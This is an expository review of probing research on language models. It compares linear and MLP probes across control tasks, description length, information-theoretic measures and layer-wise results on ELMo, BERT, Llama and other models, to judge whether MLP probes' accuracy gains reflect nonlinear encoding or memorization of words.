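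Dropout lowered the linear probe's control accuracy but slightly raised that of both MLPs. One possible reason is that dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a probe does well on its training sentences and worse on new ones. Memorizing a word type's random tag isn't overfitting in this sense, because a probe that has learned the tag of "blind" will get it right in new sentences too. A method that improves accuracy on new sentences can therefore also improve memorization.

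Hewitt and Liang write at one point that a dropout of 0.4 increased selectivity only for MLP-1 on dependencies, but in their table selectivity also rose by 3.8 points for the linear probe and 10.1 for the bilinear one. Dropout made the bilinear probe far more selective than the weight decay they finally chose for it, with accuracy on real heads only 0.6 points lower. The chosen weight decay raised the bilinear probe's control accuracy compared with default settings, and selectivity improved only because accuracy on real heads rose even more.

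Training on fewer sentences made the tagging probes more selective, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that real tags require fewer examples than random ones. But selectivity rises partly because a smaller training set contains fewer word types. More of the words in the development set are then new, which lowers the highest possible control accuracy for every probe. Accuracy on real tags falls less because a probe can often tag a new word from its similarity to known ones.

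Weight decay is less convenient than a small hidden width because only some values gave both high accuracy and high selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang found no obvious way to tell in advance which values would.

### Whether the MLP used its capacity to memorize

Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's small gain on real tags "may be explained by increased probe expressivity". The caution is warranted because the control task shows only that MLP-1 could have memorized its extra 40 or so correct tags.

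The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a toy language to show how memorization could help a probe on a real task. The language has three parts of speech, Q, R and S, but the model represents words with only two symbols, which don't distinguish R from S. If the representation also identifies each word, a probe can learn from its training labels which words are usually R and which are usually S. The probe would then separate R from S even though the model does not.

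Whether this happened with ELMo depends on which words account for the MLP's gain. They might all be words with one usual tag that the linear probe failed to learn, or words like "blind", whose tag depends on the sentence, with ELMo encoding the difference nonlinearly. Selectivity would be the same in either case, because the control accuracies come from probes trained on different labels.

The arithmetic makes the limitation clear:

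selectivity gap = accuracy gap − difference in control accuracy

For tags, the selectivity gap is 0.1 − 21.6 = −21.5 points. It is negative because the MLP's gain over the linear probe was larger on random labels than on real ones. The gap does not show how much of the 0.1-point gain on real labels is memorized and how much is linguistic.

The restricted probes provide some further evidence. If memorization caused the accuracy gap, the gap should tend to widen when the MLP's lead on the control task widens:

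| Task and setting | Accuracy gap (MLP-1) | Difference in control accuracy | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, default | 0.1 | 21.6 | −21.5 |
| Tags, dropout of 0.4 | 0.4 | 26.1 | −25.7 |
| Tags, rank or width 10 | 0.2 | 16.6 | −16.4 |
| Dependencies, default | 3.3 | 10.6 | −7.3 |
| Dependencies, dropout of 0.4 | 3.4 | 19.4 | −16.0 |
| Dependencies, tuned | −0.5 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The accuracy gaps on tags are too small to show a pattern. On dependencies, dropout almost doubled MLP-1's lead on the control task but barely changed its lead on real heads. Dropout also lowered the bilinear probe's accuracy by 8.7 points on the control task and raised it by 1.4 points on real heads, so the bilinear probe evidently did not need the lost memorization capacity to find heads. Both results are evidence against memorization as the main cause of the dependency gap.

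The tuning results suggest the opposite. When tuning reduced MLP-1's lead on the control task to 1.2 points, its lead on real heads disappeared. But MLP-1's stronger weight decay could have hurt its performance on both tasks.

The dependency control task also poorly imitates the memorizing that would help a parser. A probe might usefully learn that "the" depends on a noun shortly after it, but none of the three random rules has this form. To follow the rules, a probe must also recognize from the vectors which candidate is the first or last word in the sentence, so its control accuracy partly measures how well it detects position.

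Probes other than MLPs can also have negative selectivity. On vectors from an untrained network, Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe had a selectivity of −4.3. It followed the random rules about as well as on ELMo's first layer but found far fewer of the real heads. Selectivity thus depends on how hard the real task is with a given set of vectors, as well as on how much the probe memorizes.

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from low selectivity. Li and Subramani blame spurious correlations when the MLP is less selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, draws a weaker conclusion, that one cannot tell whether the probe relied on spurious features. Ferreira and colleagues similarly treat low selectivity as a reason to trust an accuracy less. The weaker reading is the one that the control task supports. (*Information-Theoretic Probing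 for Linguistic Structure* objects more fundamentally to separating what the vector encodes from what the probe learns.)

Li and Subramani's own results show the problem on newer models. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracy of their probes. For English inflection, halfway through each model, the MLP with 64 hidden units compares with the linear probe as follows:

| Model | Accuracy gap | Difference in control accuracy | Selectivity gap |
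|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.6 | 14.6 | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 7.1 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.3 | −6.1 | 5.8 |

On BERT-base and Llama 3.1, as Hewitt and Liang found on ELMo, the MLP gained a little over the linear probe on real labels and a lot on random labels. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP memorized less than the linear probe and was therefore more selective, although it was slightly less accurate on inflection. The MLP may have trained badly, since some values in this model's middle layers reach about 8,000, which can make step-by-step training difficult. The linear probe doesn't need such training because a formula gives its weights directly. The sign of the selectivity gap is therefore not enough to establish a nonlinear code (if positive) or memorization (if negative).

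Selectivity is least informative when the real label depends almost entirely on the word type. Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict lexemes, the dictionary words behind the forms in a text. Chinese words rarely change form, so a Chinese word type nearly always has one fixed lexeme, just as it has one fixed random label in the control task. The linear probe's selectivity was practically zero in all the models they tested on Chinese, even where its accuracy was above 95%, and no representation could have made it much higher.

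### Measuring the effort with description length

Voita and Titov ran the part-of-speech control task again with a different measure. They asked how many bits it would take to send all the tags to someone who already has ELMo's vectors. A probe that assigns high probability to the right tags makes the message shorter. With *p* as the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag *y* for vector *x*, the tags cost

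−Σ log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over all the words. A tag with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 costs three. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total, called the description length, includes the cost of the probe as well. If a probe needs a long list of memorized exceptions, the total will be high even if its predictions are accurate.

Voita and Titov calculated the total in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It uses few bits for weights whose exact values hardly matter, and training removes hidden units that would add more bits than they save. In the online code, the sender and receiver train identical probes on the first 0.1% of the tags, use them to encode the next 0.1%, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks. Because both train the same probe,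 the sender never has to send the weights. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks poorly, which lengthens the message.

They used an MLP-2 with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, one of the designs that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, it gave these results:

| Measure | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 97.5% | 91.9% |
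| Variational code | 85,000 bits | 470,000 bits |
| Online code | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
| Hidden units left by the variational code | 55 and 35 | 272 and 260 |

The accuracies differ by only 5.6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Over the 950,028 words in the training set, the variational code averages about 0.09 bits per real tag and 0.49 per random tag. A code that treated all 45 tags as equally likely would need about 5.5 bits per tag.

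The variational code also removed some of the 1,024 input entries. The probe for real tags has about 40,000 weights left, and the probe for random tags has about 307,000. The linear probe has 46,080. An MLP trained on real tags therefore needs only a small part of the capacity shown by its control accuracy. But it could still be memorizing, because a much smaller MLP-2, with 50 units in each hidden layer, learned 82.7% of the random tags.

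Description length also depended less than selectivity on the choice of probe. Voita and Titov tested MLP-1 and MLP-2 at five widths, from 50 to 1,000 units. On ELMo's first layer, selectivity ranged from 5.0 to 15.6 points, while the variational code for real tags stayed between 82,000 and 85,000 bits. The code for random tags varied more, from 468,000 to 648,000 bits, but was always at least 5.5 times as long as the code for real tags.

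In a blog post about the work, Voita (2020) objects to Hewitt and Liang's practice of choosing probe settings by selectivity. If researchers adjust a probe until it does badly on one control task, they cannot know whether it is still suitable for other tasks.

Accuracy and code length can even differ on which task is easier. On ELMo's input vectors, which carry no context, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the variational code was shorter for real tags with all ten. Even without context, words of the same category evidently have vectors similar enough to shorten the code for real tags. A short code is therefore evidence that the vectors reflect parts of speech, but not that the model worked out a word's tag from its sentence.

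A second hidden layer isn't worth adding on this task, since at a width of 1,000 the variational code for real tags was 82,000 bits with MLP-1 and 85,000 with MLP-2. Voita and Titov trained only MLPs, so their results don't show whether the first hidden layer is worth adding to a linear probe.

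## How much of the score comes from word identity

To estimate how much of a probe's score comes from recognizing words, researchers change the vectors it receives or the words they test it on. Control tasks don't measure this, only how much a probe could memorize. The results suggest that knowing the word is enough for most of the score on part-of-speech tags and entities, and for somewhat less on dependencies and roles. Most of these experiments used only one kind of probe, so they can't explain the accuracy gap between linear probes and MLPs. The most direct test found that an MLP's lead on part-of-speech tags almost disappeared for words missing from the probe's training data.

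### Scores without context

The simplest test is to train the same probe on vectors that contain no information about the rest of the sentence. Tenney and colleagues call the result a lexical baseline. For ELMo, they used the layer that builds each word's vector from its spelling. They compared this baseline with a probe on a mixture of all ELMo's layers, including the spelling layer, so the second probe could use everything available to the first.

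| Task | F1 without context | F1 with full ELMo | Share of the shortfall that context removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 90.4 | 96.7 | 66% |
| Entities | 92.0 | 95.6 | 44% |
| Dependency labels | 80.4 | 93.9 | 69% |
| Semantic roles | 74.1 | 90.1 | 62% |

A probe given only the name scores 92.0 on entities, since a name like "Disney" usually refers to the same type of thing. Context adds most on roles, mainly core roles such as agent and patient, where it raises the score from 73.6 to 92.6. On other roles, such as purpose and cause, it raises the score only from 75.4 to 84.1. BERT-large gave similar results, scoring 88.1 on tags without context and 96.9 with it, and 76.5 and 92.3 on roles.

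Most of the useful context comes from nearby words. When Tenney and colleagues also gave the baseline probe one word on each side, it closed 72% of the gap to full ELMo, averaged over their tasks. With two words on each side, it closed 79%.

Some of the gain from context does not depend on what ELMo learned. Tenney and colleagues kept the spelling layer but gave every later layer random weights, and the scores still rose above the lexical baseline. ELMo's learned weights accounted for a little over 70% of the full improvement. Random layers still mix neighboring words into each vector, so a score above the baseline may include some memorization.

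Memorization accounts for only part of the baseline score. ELMo's developers trained the spelling layer along with the rest of the model, so similar words can have similar vectors, and a probe can use that similarity to label a word that was not in its training data. Tenney and colleagues used only their MLP probe, so their baselines can't show the accuracy gap between linear and MLP probes. Conia and Navigli ran both kinds of probe on role sets and found a smaller gap without context than with it.

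### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a vector that encodes a property and a probe that learned the task. They call it a "false dichotomy". In their view, probing estimates mutual information, which is the amount by which a vector *R* reduces uncertainty about a label *T*:

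I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty before seeing the vector and H(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards, both in bits. Nobody knows the remaining uncertainty exactly, but a probe gives an estimate. Its average cost per label, computed with the same logarithm that Voita and Titov use, is

cost = H(*T* | *R*) + estimation error

The error measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Because this error is never negative, a probe can overestimate the remaining uncertainty but can underestimate it only through chance variation in the test data.

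For English tags, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. If a probe reduces it to 0.23 bits, the vector holds at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A weaker probe that leaves 0.40 bits would give a lower bound of only 3.21 bits. On this account, an MLP that outperforms a linear probe gives a better estimate of the information in the vector, and researchers have no reason to restrict it.

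Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also see nothing wrong with memorization, because people memorize words when they learn a language. They disagree with Hewitt and Liang about the example of company names, where the MLP made more mistakes on words like "Systems". Because the MLP was more accurate overall, they expect it to mislead researchers less often, and they recommend an even better probe.

### What BERT adds to the word

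Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues separate context from word identity using a control function, which replaces each contextual vector with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the uncertainty remaining with the fixed vector minus that remaining with the contextual one. They measured this gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the best.

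The table compares BERT with two kinds of fixed vector: fastText vectors and vectors that start out random and only identify the word. It gives BERT's gain over each as a percentage of the initial uncertainty, for five of the languages.

| Language | Tags: gain over fastText | Tags: gain over identity | Dependency labels: gain over fastText | Dependency labels: gain over identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
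| English | 4.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% | 19.9% |
| Korean | 8.8% | 27.0% | 8.7% | 26.4% |
| Finnish | −2.0% | 17.1% | 2.2% | 26.0% |
| Turkish | −4.2% | 17.1% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Tamil | −3.5% | 31.4% | 1.6% | 33.7% |

BERT beat fastText on tags in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9%. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues conclude that a word's tag depends mostly on the word itself, and that tagging is not a very informative task for studying contextual models.

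The result depends heavily on which fixed vectors are the control. BERT gained on tags in every language, by 6.9% to 31.4%, over vectors that only identify the word. FastText computes its vectors from the word, so in principle they cannot hold more information than the word's identity. In practice, related words have similar fastText vectors, which helps a probe tag words that are rare or absent in the training data. This makes fastText much harder to beat than vectors that only identify the word.

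The percentages also make BERT's contribution look small because they are measured against the initial uncertainty, including the part that the word alone removes. On English dependency labels, the initial uncertainty is 4.48 bits, of which fastText leaves 1.00 and BERT leaves 0.45. BERT therefore removes more than half of what fastText leaves, but this reduction is only 12% of the initial uncertainty.

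The negative gains are estimation errors, because a contextual vector identifies its word and so cannot hold less information than the fixed vector. The MLPs evidently failed to extract some of the information in BERT's vectors, even though each was the best of 50. *Pareto Probing* averages the vectors of word pieces, which may have made this harder.

### Why ease of extraction matters

The same theory implies that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives every sentence a different set of vectors, so the vectors determine the sentence and hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept this conclusion. They acknowledge that BERT may make the information easier to extract, but they leave defining "easier" to later work.

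This is a serious limitation when comparing linear and MLP probes. Both receive the same vector, so the accuracy gap can only reflect how easily each probe extracts the information.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that measures of information should not assume unlimited computation. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader can use that information only by breaking the encryption. The researchers prefer V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. Choosing a family then means adopting a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. A linear probe tests the hypothesis that a weighted sum is enough to recover the property.

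Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how easily a probe can extract information by how much training data it needs. They trained probes on samples ranging from a single example to a whole treebank, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. Probes needed far more examples to do well with random word vectors than with fastText, although both kinds of vector identify the word. On dependency labels with very few examples, BERT and similar models did worse than a guess based on label frequencies alone, because the probes overfitted. The paper also withdraws the claim in *Pareto Probing* that research needs harder tasks than tagging, since tagging is hard enough when examples are scarce. The probes had zero, one or two hidden layers, chosen at random, and the paper does not report results for linear and MLP probes separately.

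### Untrained models and smaller training sets

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used the amount of training data to detect memorization. They trained an MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units to predict Penn Treebank tags from a forward and a backward LSTM language model. They also trained the same probe on an LSTM with random weights. For comparison, a lookup table gave each word its most common tag.

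| Share of the probe's training data | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

These scores are for the first LSTM layer. With all the data, the untrained network is only 3.0 points behind the trained one. With 1% of the data, it is 20.3 points behind and does worse than the lookup table. On a harder set of 1,327 tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbors, the trained network's lead similarly grows from 7.6 points to 23.0.

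Zhang and Bowman suggest that the untrained network preserves the identities of nearby words, and that an MLP trained on enough examples memorizes which combinations go with which tags. To check this, they trained MLPs to identify a neighboring word from a single vector. The untrained networks did better at this than any of the trained ones, so the trained models' higher tagging scores cannot come from preserving the identities of neighboring words better.

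This does not rule out memorization on the trained model. But the MLP's score on that model fell by only 1.9 points when the MLP was trained on 1% of the examples, so the score cannot have depended much on memorizing rare words and combinations. The MLP could still have memorized the tags of common words, which occur even in a few hundred sentences.

Training also changes the word vectors at the network's input. When trained on all the data, the MLP scored about the same on random word vectors (90.2%) as on trained ones (90.6%). With 1% of the data, it scored 79.1% on random vectors and 89.7% on trained ones. Given enough examples, a probe can learn each word's tag from an arbitrary vector, but with few examples it needs similar words to have similar vectors. Zhang and Bowman did not train a linear probe, so their results do not show whether one would have relied less on the extra data.

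### Giving the probe the word for free

Subtracting a lexical baseline can underestimate what context contributes. For example, a vector might record a word's part of speech only when it differs from the usual one, as with "blind" used as a verb. Most words have their usual tag, so a probe on this vector would score below the baseline, even though the vector holds exactly the information the baseline lacks.

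Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the probe the context-free vector *B* in both conditions. With *h* as the contextual vector and 0 as a vector of zeros, they compute

contribution of context = score([*B*; *h*]) − score([*B*; 0])

Since *B* is always available, the contextual vector only needs to supply what *B* lacks. Hewitt and colleagues call this conditional probing. They applied it to ELMo with linear probes and measured the results in bits, so a higher number means context removed more uncertainty.

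| Property | Layer 1: subtraction | Layer 1: conditional | Layer 2: subtraction | Layer 2: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags (17 types) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Entities | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Conditioning makes little difference in the first layer. In the second layer, it raises the contribution on tags from 0.16 to 0.20 bits, which suggests that this layer had lost some information about the word but kept more of the information from context. Hewitt and colleagues found the same on RoBERTa, where tag information beyond the word's identity lasts into deeper layers than simple subtraction suggests.

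A linear probe cannot make full use of the paired vectors because it adds a score from *B* to a score from *h*, which gives the context the same effect for every word. An MLP can use the context differently for different words. Repeating the experiment with both probes would therefore be informative, but nobody seems to have published this comparison. If an MLP only memorized each word's usual tag, it could do so from *B* in both conditions, so most of that benefit would cancel in the subtraction.

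### Replacing familiar words with nonsense

Another approach keeps the grammar of a sentence and changes its words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two syntax probes on ordinary English and tested them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, in which many nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs are replaced with invented words that have the right endings. "She pushes the old cart" might become "she blonts the frum splove". The correct syntax tree stays the same, so a probe that used only grammar should do equally well on both versions.

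The two probes were the structural probe, which predicts distances in the tree, and the perceptron probe, which learns the same kind of distance but is trained to produce the right tree. Despite its name, the perceptron probe has no hidden layer, so it is not an MLP.

Both probes did worse on nonsense words with all three models, which were the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa:

- **Perceptron probe:** The share of arcs it found fell by an average of 15.4 points. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fastText with each word's position.
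- **Structural probe:** Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored this probe by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from simply linking each word to the next.

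The drop only roughly shows how much the probes relied on familiar words, because invented words also disturb the language model, which must compute vectors for words it has never encountered. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about whether BERT encodes syntax. They say that a fair test would train the probes on nonsense sentences too, but they had too few invented words to do this.

If MLP probes depend more on familiar words than linear probes do, their scores should fall further on these sentences, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not test an MLP.

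### Removing test items that repeat the training data

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, trained linear probes and MLPs with 1,024 hidden units. They removed test items that a probe could answer from memory because the same word, phrase or pair had appeared in training, then scored the probes on the rest.

The main comparison was between pretrained and random models. On dependency labels in the English Web Treebank, an MLP on pretrained BERT scored about 86% when the test set repeated training data and 80.6% after the repeats were removed. An MLP on random BERT fell from about 58% to 42.4%. Random models therefore look better than they should when the test set repeats the training data.

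The same results give the accuracy gap before and after the removal. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report each score on the reduced test set and the percentage by which it fell, and the score on the full set follows by division. For pretrained BERT, the gaps and error reductions are:

| Task and corpus | Share of items removed | Gap before | Gap after | Error reduction before | Error reduction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
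| Tags, Penn Treebank | 97% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 10% | 6% |
| Tags, English Web Treebank | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9% | 1% |
| Entities, CoNLL 2003 | 87% | 0.1 | −1.4 | 4% | −11% |
| Dependency labels, English Web Treebank | 38% | 10.4 | 11.2 | 43% | 37% |
| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 62% | 6.6 | 8.3 | 49% | 39% |
| Roles, OntoNotes | 32% | 11.4 | 12.5 | 42% | 39% |

On tags, the MLP eliminates a smaller share of the linear probe's errors once the repeated words are removed, as one would expect if part of its advantage came from memory. On dependency labels and roles, most of the advantage remains: the gap in points grows, although the error reduction falls a little. RoBERTa's gaps on these two tasks also grow slightly.

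However, removing items seen in training is a much weaker test for pairs than for single words. It removes a pair only if that same pair occurred in training, so most of the remaining pairs can still consist of familiar words. An MLP that had memorized that "the" is usually a determiner would keep that advantage.

The large gaps on pairs may also be partly due to the experimental design. Ray Choudhury and Kalra average the vectors of the two words before giving them to the probe. A linear probe must then use the same weights for both words, so it cannot treat the head and its dependent differently. In *Pareto Probing*, linear probes were almost as good as MLPs at labeling dependencies.

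The entity results give more reason to doubt that MLPs generally do better on that task. On OntoNotes, where the probe receives the whole name, the linear probe beat the MLP by 3.6 points on the full test set and by 3.4 points after the removal. Each probe was trained for only three passes through the data, so the MLP may have needed more training.

The removal rule is not entirely clear. Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the removed items as having only one label in training. If that were true for Penn Treebank tags, a lookup table could tag 97% of test words correctly, but Zhang and Bowman's lookup table got only 89.9% right. The removed items must therefore include many words that occur with several tags in training.

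### The gap on seen and unseen words

If memorization causes the accuracy gap, the MLP's lead should shrink on words absent from its training data. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (Rosa et al., 2020) tests this for part-of-speech tags.

To compare seen and unseen words fairly, Rosa and colleagues split the available sentences into two random halves and trained the probe on only one. They counted a word as seen if it occurred only in the training half, and as unseen if it occurred only in the other. The two groups therefore have similar frequencies and differ only by chance. Without this split, the unseen words would tend to be rare and might be harder for reasons other than being unseen.

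They probed a system that translates Czech into English, using a linear probe and an MLP-1 with 512 hidden units. They repeated each experiment ten times with different splits. With 30,000 training sentences, the results were:

| Vectors | Test words | Linear | MLP-1 | Accuracy gap | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Seen | 95.8 | 97.7 | 1.9 | 45% |
| Contextual | Unseen | 95.9 | 96.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
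| Without context | Seen | 93.5 | 98.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Without context | Unseen | 88.0 | 94.2 | 6.2 | 52% |

On contextual vectors, the MLP's lead shrinks by about nine tenths on unseen words, to 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between runs. The linear probe does equally well on seen and unseen words, so having seen a word before gave it no measurable benefit. This is the clearest evidence that an MLP's advantage on tags can come mainly from memorizing words.

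With context-free vectors, the gap is instead larger on unseen words. The MLP must have learned a rule that applied to unseen words and that a linear probe could not express. Qian and colleagues also found that the MLP did better on unseen words with context-free vectors. An accuracy gap can therefore reflect a nonlinear code in one layer of a model and memorization in another.

The amount of training data also changes the explanation. On contextual vectors, the gaps were:

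| Training sentences | Gap on seen words | Gap on unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 30,000 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

With 100 training sentences, the MLP's lead over the linear probe was almost as large on unseen words as on seen ones, so memorization explains little of that gap. The MLP learned more from the few examples. With more data, the linear probe caught up on unseen words, but the MLP kept its lead on seen words.

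These figures mostly cover less common words, because Rosa and colleagues leave out words that occur in both halves, as frequent words almost always do. The method therefore cannot measure memorization of words like "that", which are both frequent and ambiguous.

The experiment also covers only one task, one language and a translation system from 2020. Acs and colleagues likewise found almost no gap on inflection when they kept the test words out of the training data, but they had no matching group of seen words. For newer models, the nearest evidence is the selectivity gap that Li and Subramani report. No one seems to have compared seen and unseen words for dependencies, entities or roles. For dependencies, a test would need to separate pairs of unseen words from new pairs of seen words.

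## How the gap changes with layer

An MLP probe's lead over a linear probe depends on which layer supplies the vectors. In ELMo, the gap is narrowest in the layer where the linear probe does best. In BERT-base and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap for inflection stays under one point at every depth that Li and Subramani report. The gap for lexemes, or dictionary words, widens above the input layer, but in Llama's last layer the MLP scores far below the linear probe.

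### ELMo's two layers and an untrained encoder

Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers of ELMo with an untrained encoder, which passes the context-free vectors from ELMo's input layer through an LSTM with random weights. Its vectors mix in neighboring words but contain nothing that ELMo learned about context. The table gives accuracy, with selectivity in parentheses. The linear probe for dependencies is bilinear.

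| Task | Vectors | Linear | MLP-1 | Accuracy gap | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Untrained encoder | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.1 (1.6) | 0.8 | 22% |
| Tags | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.3 (4.5) | 0.1 | 4% |
| Tags | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 (31.4) | 97.0 (8.8) | 0.4 | 12% |
| Dependencies | Untrained encoder | 79.9 (−4.3) | 86.5 (−9.0) | 6.6 | 33% |
| Dependencies | ELMo, layer 1 | 89.7 (6.7) | 92.5 (−1.0) | 2.8 | 27% |
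| Dependencies | ELMo, layer 2 | 84.5 (6.2) | 89.5 (1.4) | 5.0 | 32% |

On both tasks, the gap is widest on the untrained encoder and narrowest on ELMo's first layer. The simpler probe's scores depend more on the choice of vectors. On dependencies, the bilinear probe's scores range over 9.8 points and the MLP's over 6.0. The gap may be narrowest on ELMo's first layer because that layer has already done some of the computation that an MLP would otherwise do in its hidden layer.

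The choice of probe can change which vectors score higher. On part-of-speech tagging, ELMo's second layer beats the untrained encoder by 0.3 points with the linear probe but trails it by 0.1 points with the MLP. A researcher who trained only the MLP might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

Differences in the capacity to memorize do not explain these changes. On tags, the MLP's lead on random labels grows from 19.8 points on the untrained encoder to 21.6 on the first layer and 23.0 on the second, yet its lead on real tags is largest on the untrained encoder. On dependencies, its lead on random labels barely changes (11.3, 10.5 and 9.8 points), while its lead on real heads more than halves and then almost doubles. The MLP may still use more of its capacity on some vectors than on others.

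### Why the second layer is less accurate but more selective

The linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 points on random ones from ELMo's first layer to its second, so its selectivity rises by 5.4 points, from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer because it is closer to the input, so a probe on that layer can use the word itself as a clue to the tag. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy is not evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

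The results for the untrained encoder fit this account. The linear probe gets 75.7% of random tags right on this encoder, more than on either layer of ELMo, so words are easiest to identify from the untrained encoder's representations. The probe's tagging accuracy is close to its accuracy on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity is 10.8 points lower.

Hewitt and Liang write that every probe is more selective on the second layer for both tasks. But in their results, the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependencies falls from 6.7 to 6.2, because it loses more accuracy on real heads than on random ones.

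Probes on the first layer have higher accuracy on part-of-speech tags, but probes on the second have higher selectivity, so neither measure settles which layer holds more information about parts of speech. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing, which also gives the probe the word's input vector. The first layer stayed ahead on tags, but its lead shrank by at least half, because that part of the lead came from information already in the input vector. On dependency labels, the lead shrank by less than a third.

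### Lexemes and inflection in 25 models

ELMo has only two layers above its input. In a study published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Li and Subramani tested both probes across the layers of much deeper models, including GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

Li and Subramani trained separate probes to predict a word's lexeme and its inflection. "Walk" and "walked" share a lexeme, while "walked" and "jumped" share an inflection. The data come from annotated corpora in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. The English data have 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives, with 7,848 lexemes and eight inflection labels, such as plural, past and superlative. Li and Subramani used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They also trained each probe on random control labels.

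The two probes differ in more than the hidden layer:

| | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | None | 64 |
| What training minimizes | Squared distance from targets of 0 and 1 | Cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the right label |
| How training finds the weights | One formula gives the solution | Up to 100 passes through the data, ending early if the loss on held-out data stops improving |

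Li and Subramani report scores at five relative depths. In the tables below, 0% is the input vector, before the first layer has added any context, and 100% is the last layer. All results are for English.

### Inflection through the layers

| Model and probe | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, linear | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT-base, MLP | 94.1 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
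| **BERT-base, gap** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP | 92.0 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 95.8 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, gap** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Li and Subramani conclude that models keep inflection linearly accessible at every depth, and the Llama results support this well. In BERT-base, the gap is just as steady but less negligible than it looks, because the linear probe makes so few errors. The MLP makes 11% fewer errors than the linear probe at the input and about a quarter fewer between 25% and 75% depth.

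The BERT gap also does not track the MLP's advantage in memorizing labels. At the input, the MLP gets 80.2% of the random inflection labels right and the linear probe 58.6%, a lead of 21.6 points. By the last layer, words are harder to identify with either probe, and the lead shrinks to 8.2 points (42.4% against 34.2%). The gap on real labels widens slightly over the same layers. This is only weak evidence for a nonlinear encoding, because an MLP with an 8-point lead on random labels could still produce a 0.9-point gap on real labels by memorizing.

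The gap is larger than average for some word forms. Averaged over BERT-base's layers, the linear probe correctly identifies 75.9% of superlatives and the MLP 93.9%. The test set has only 52 superlatives, so the difference is about nine words. When each inflection label is weighted by its number of test words, adjectives account for more than half of the MLP's additional correct answers, although they make up only 19% of the words.

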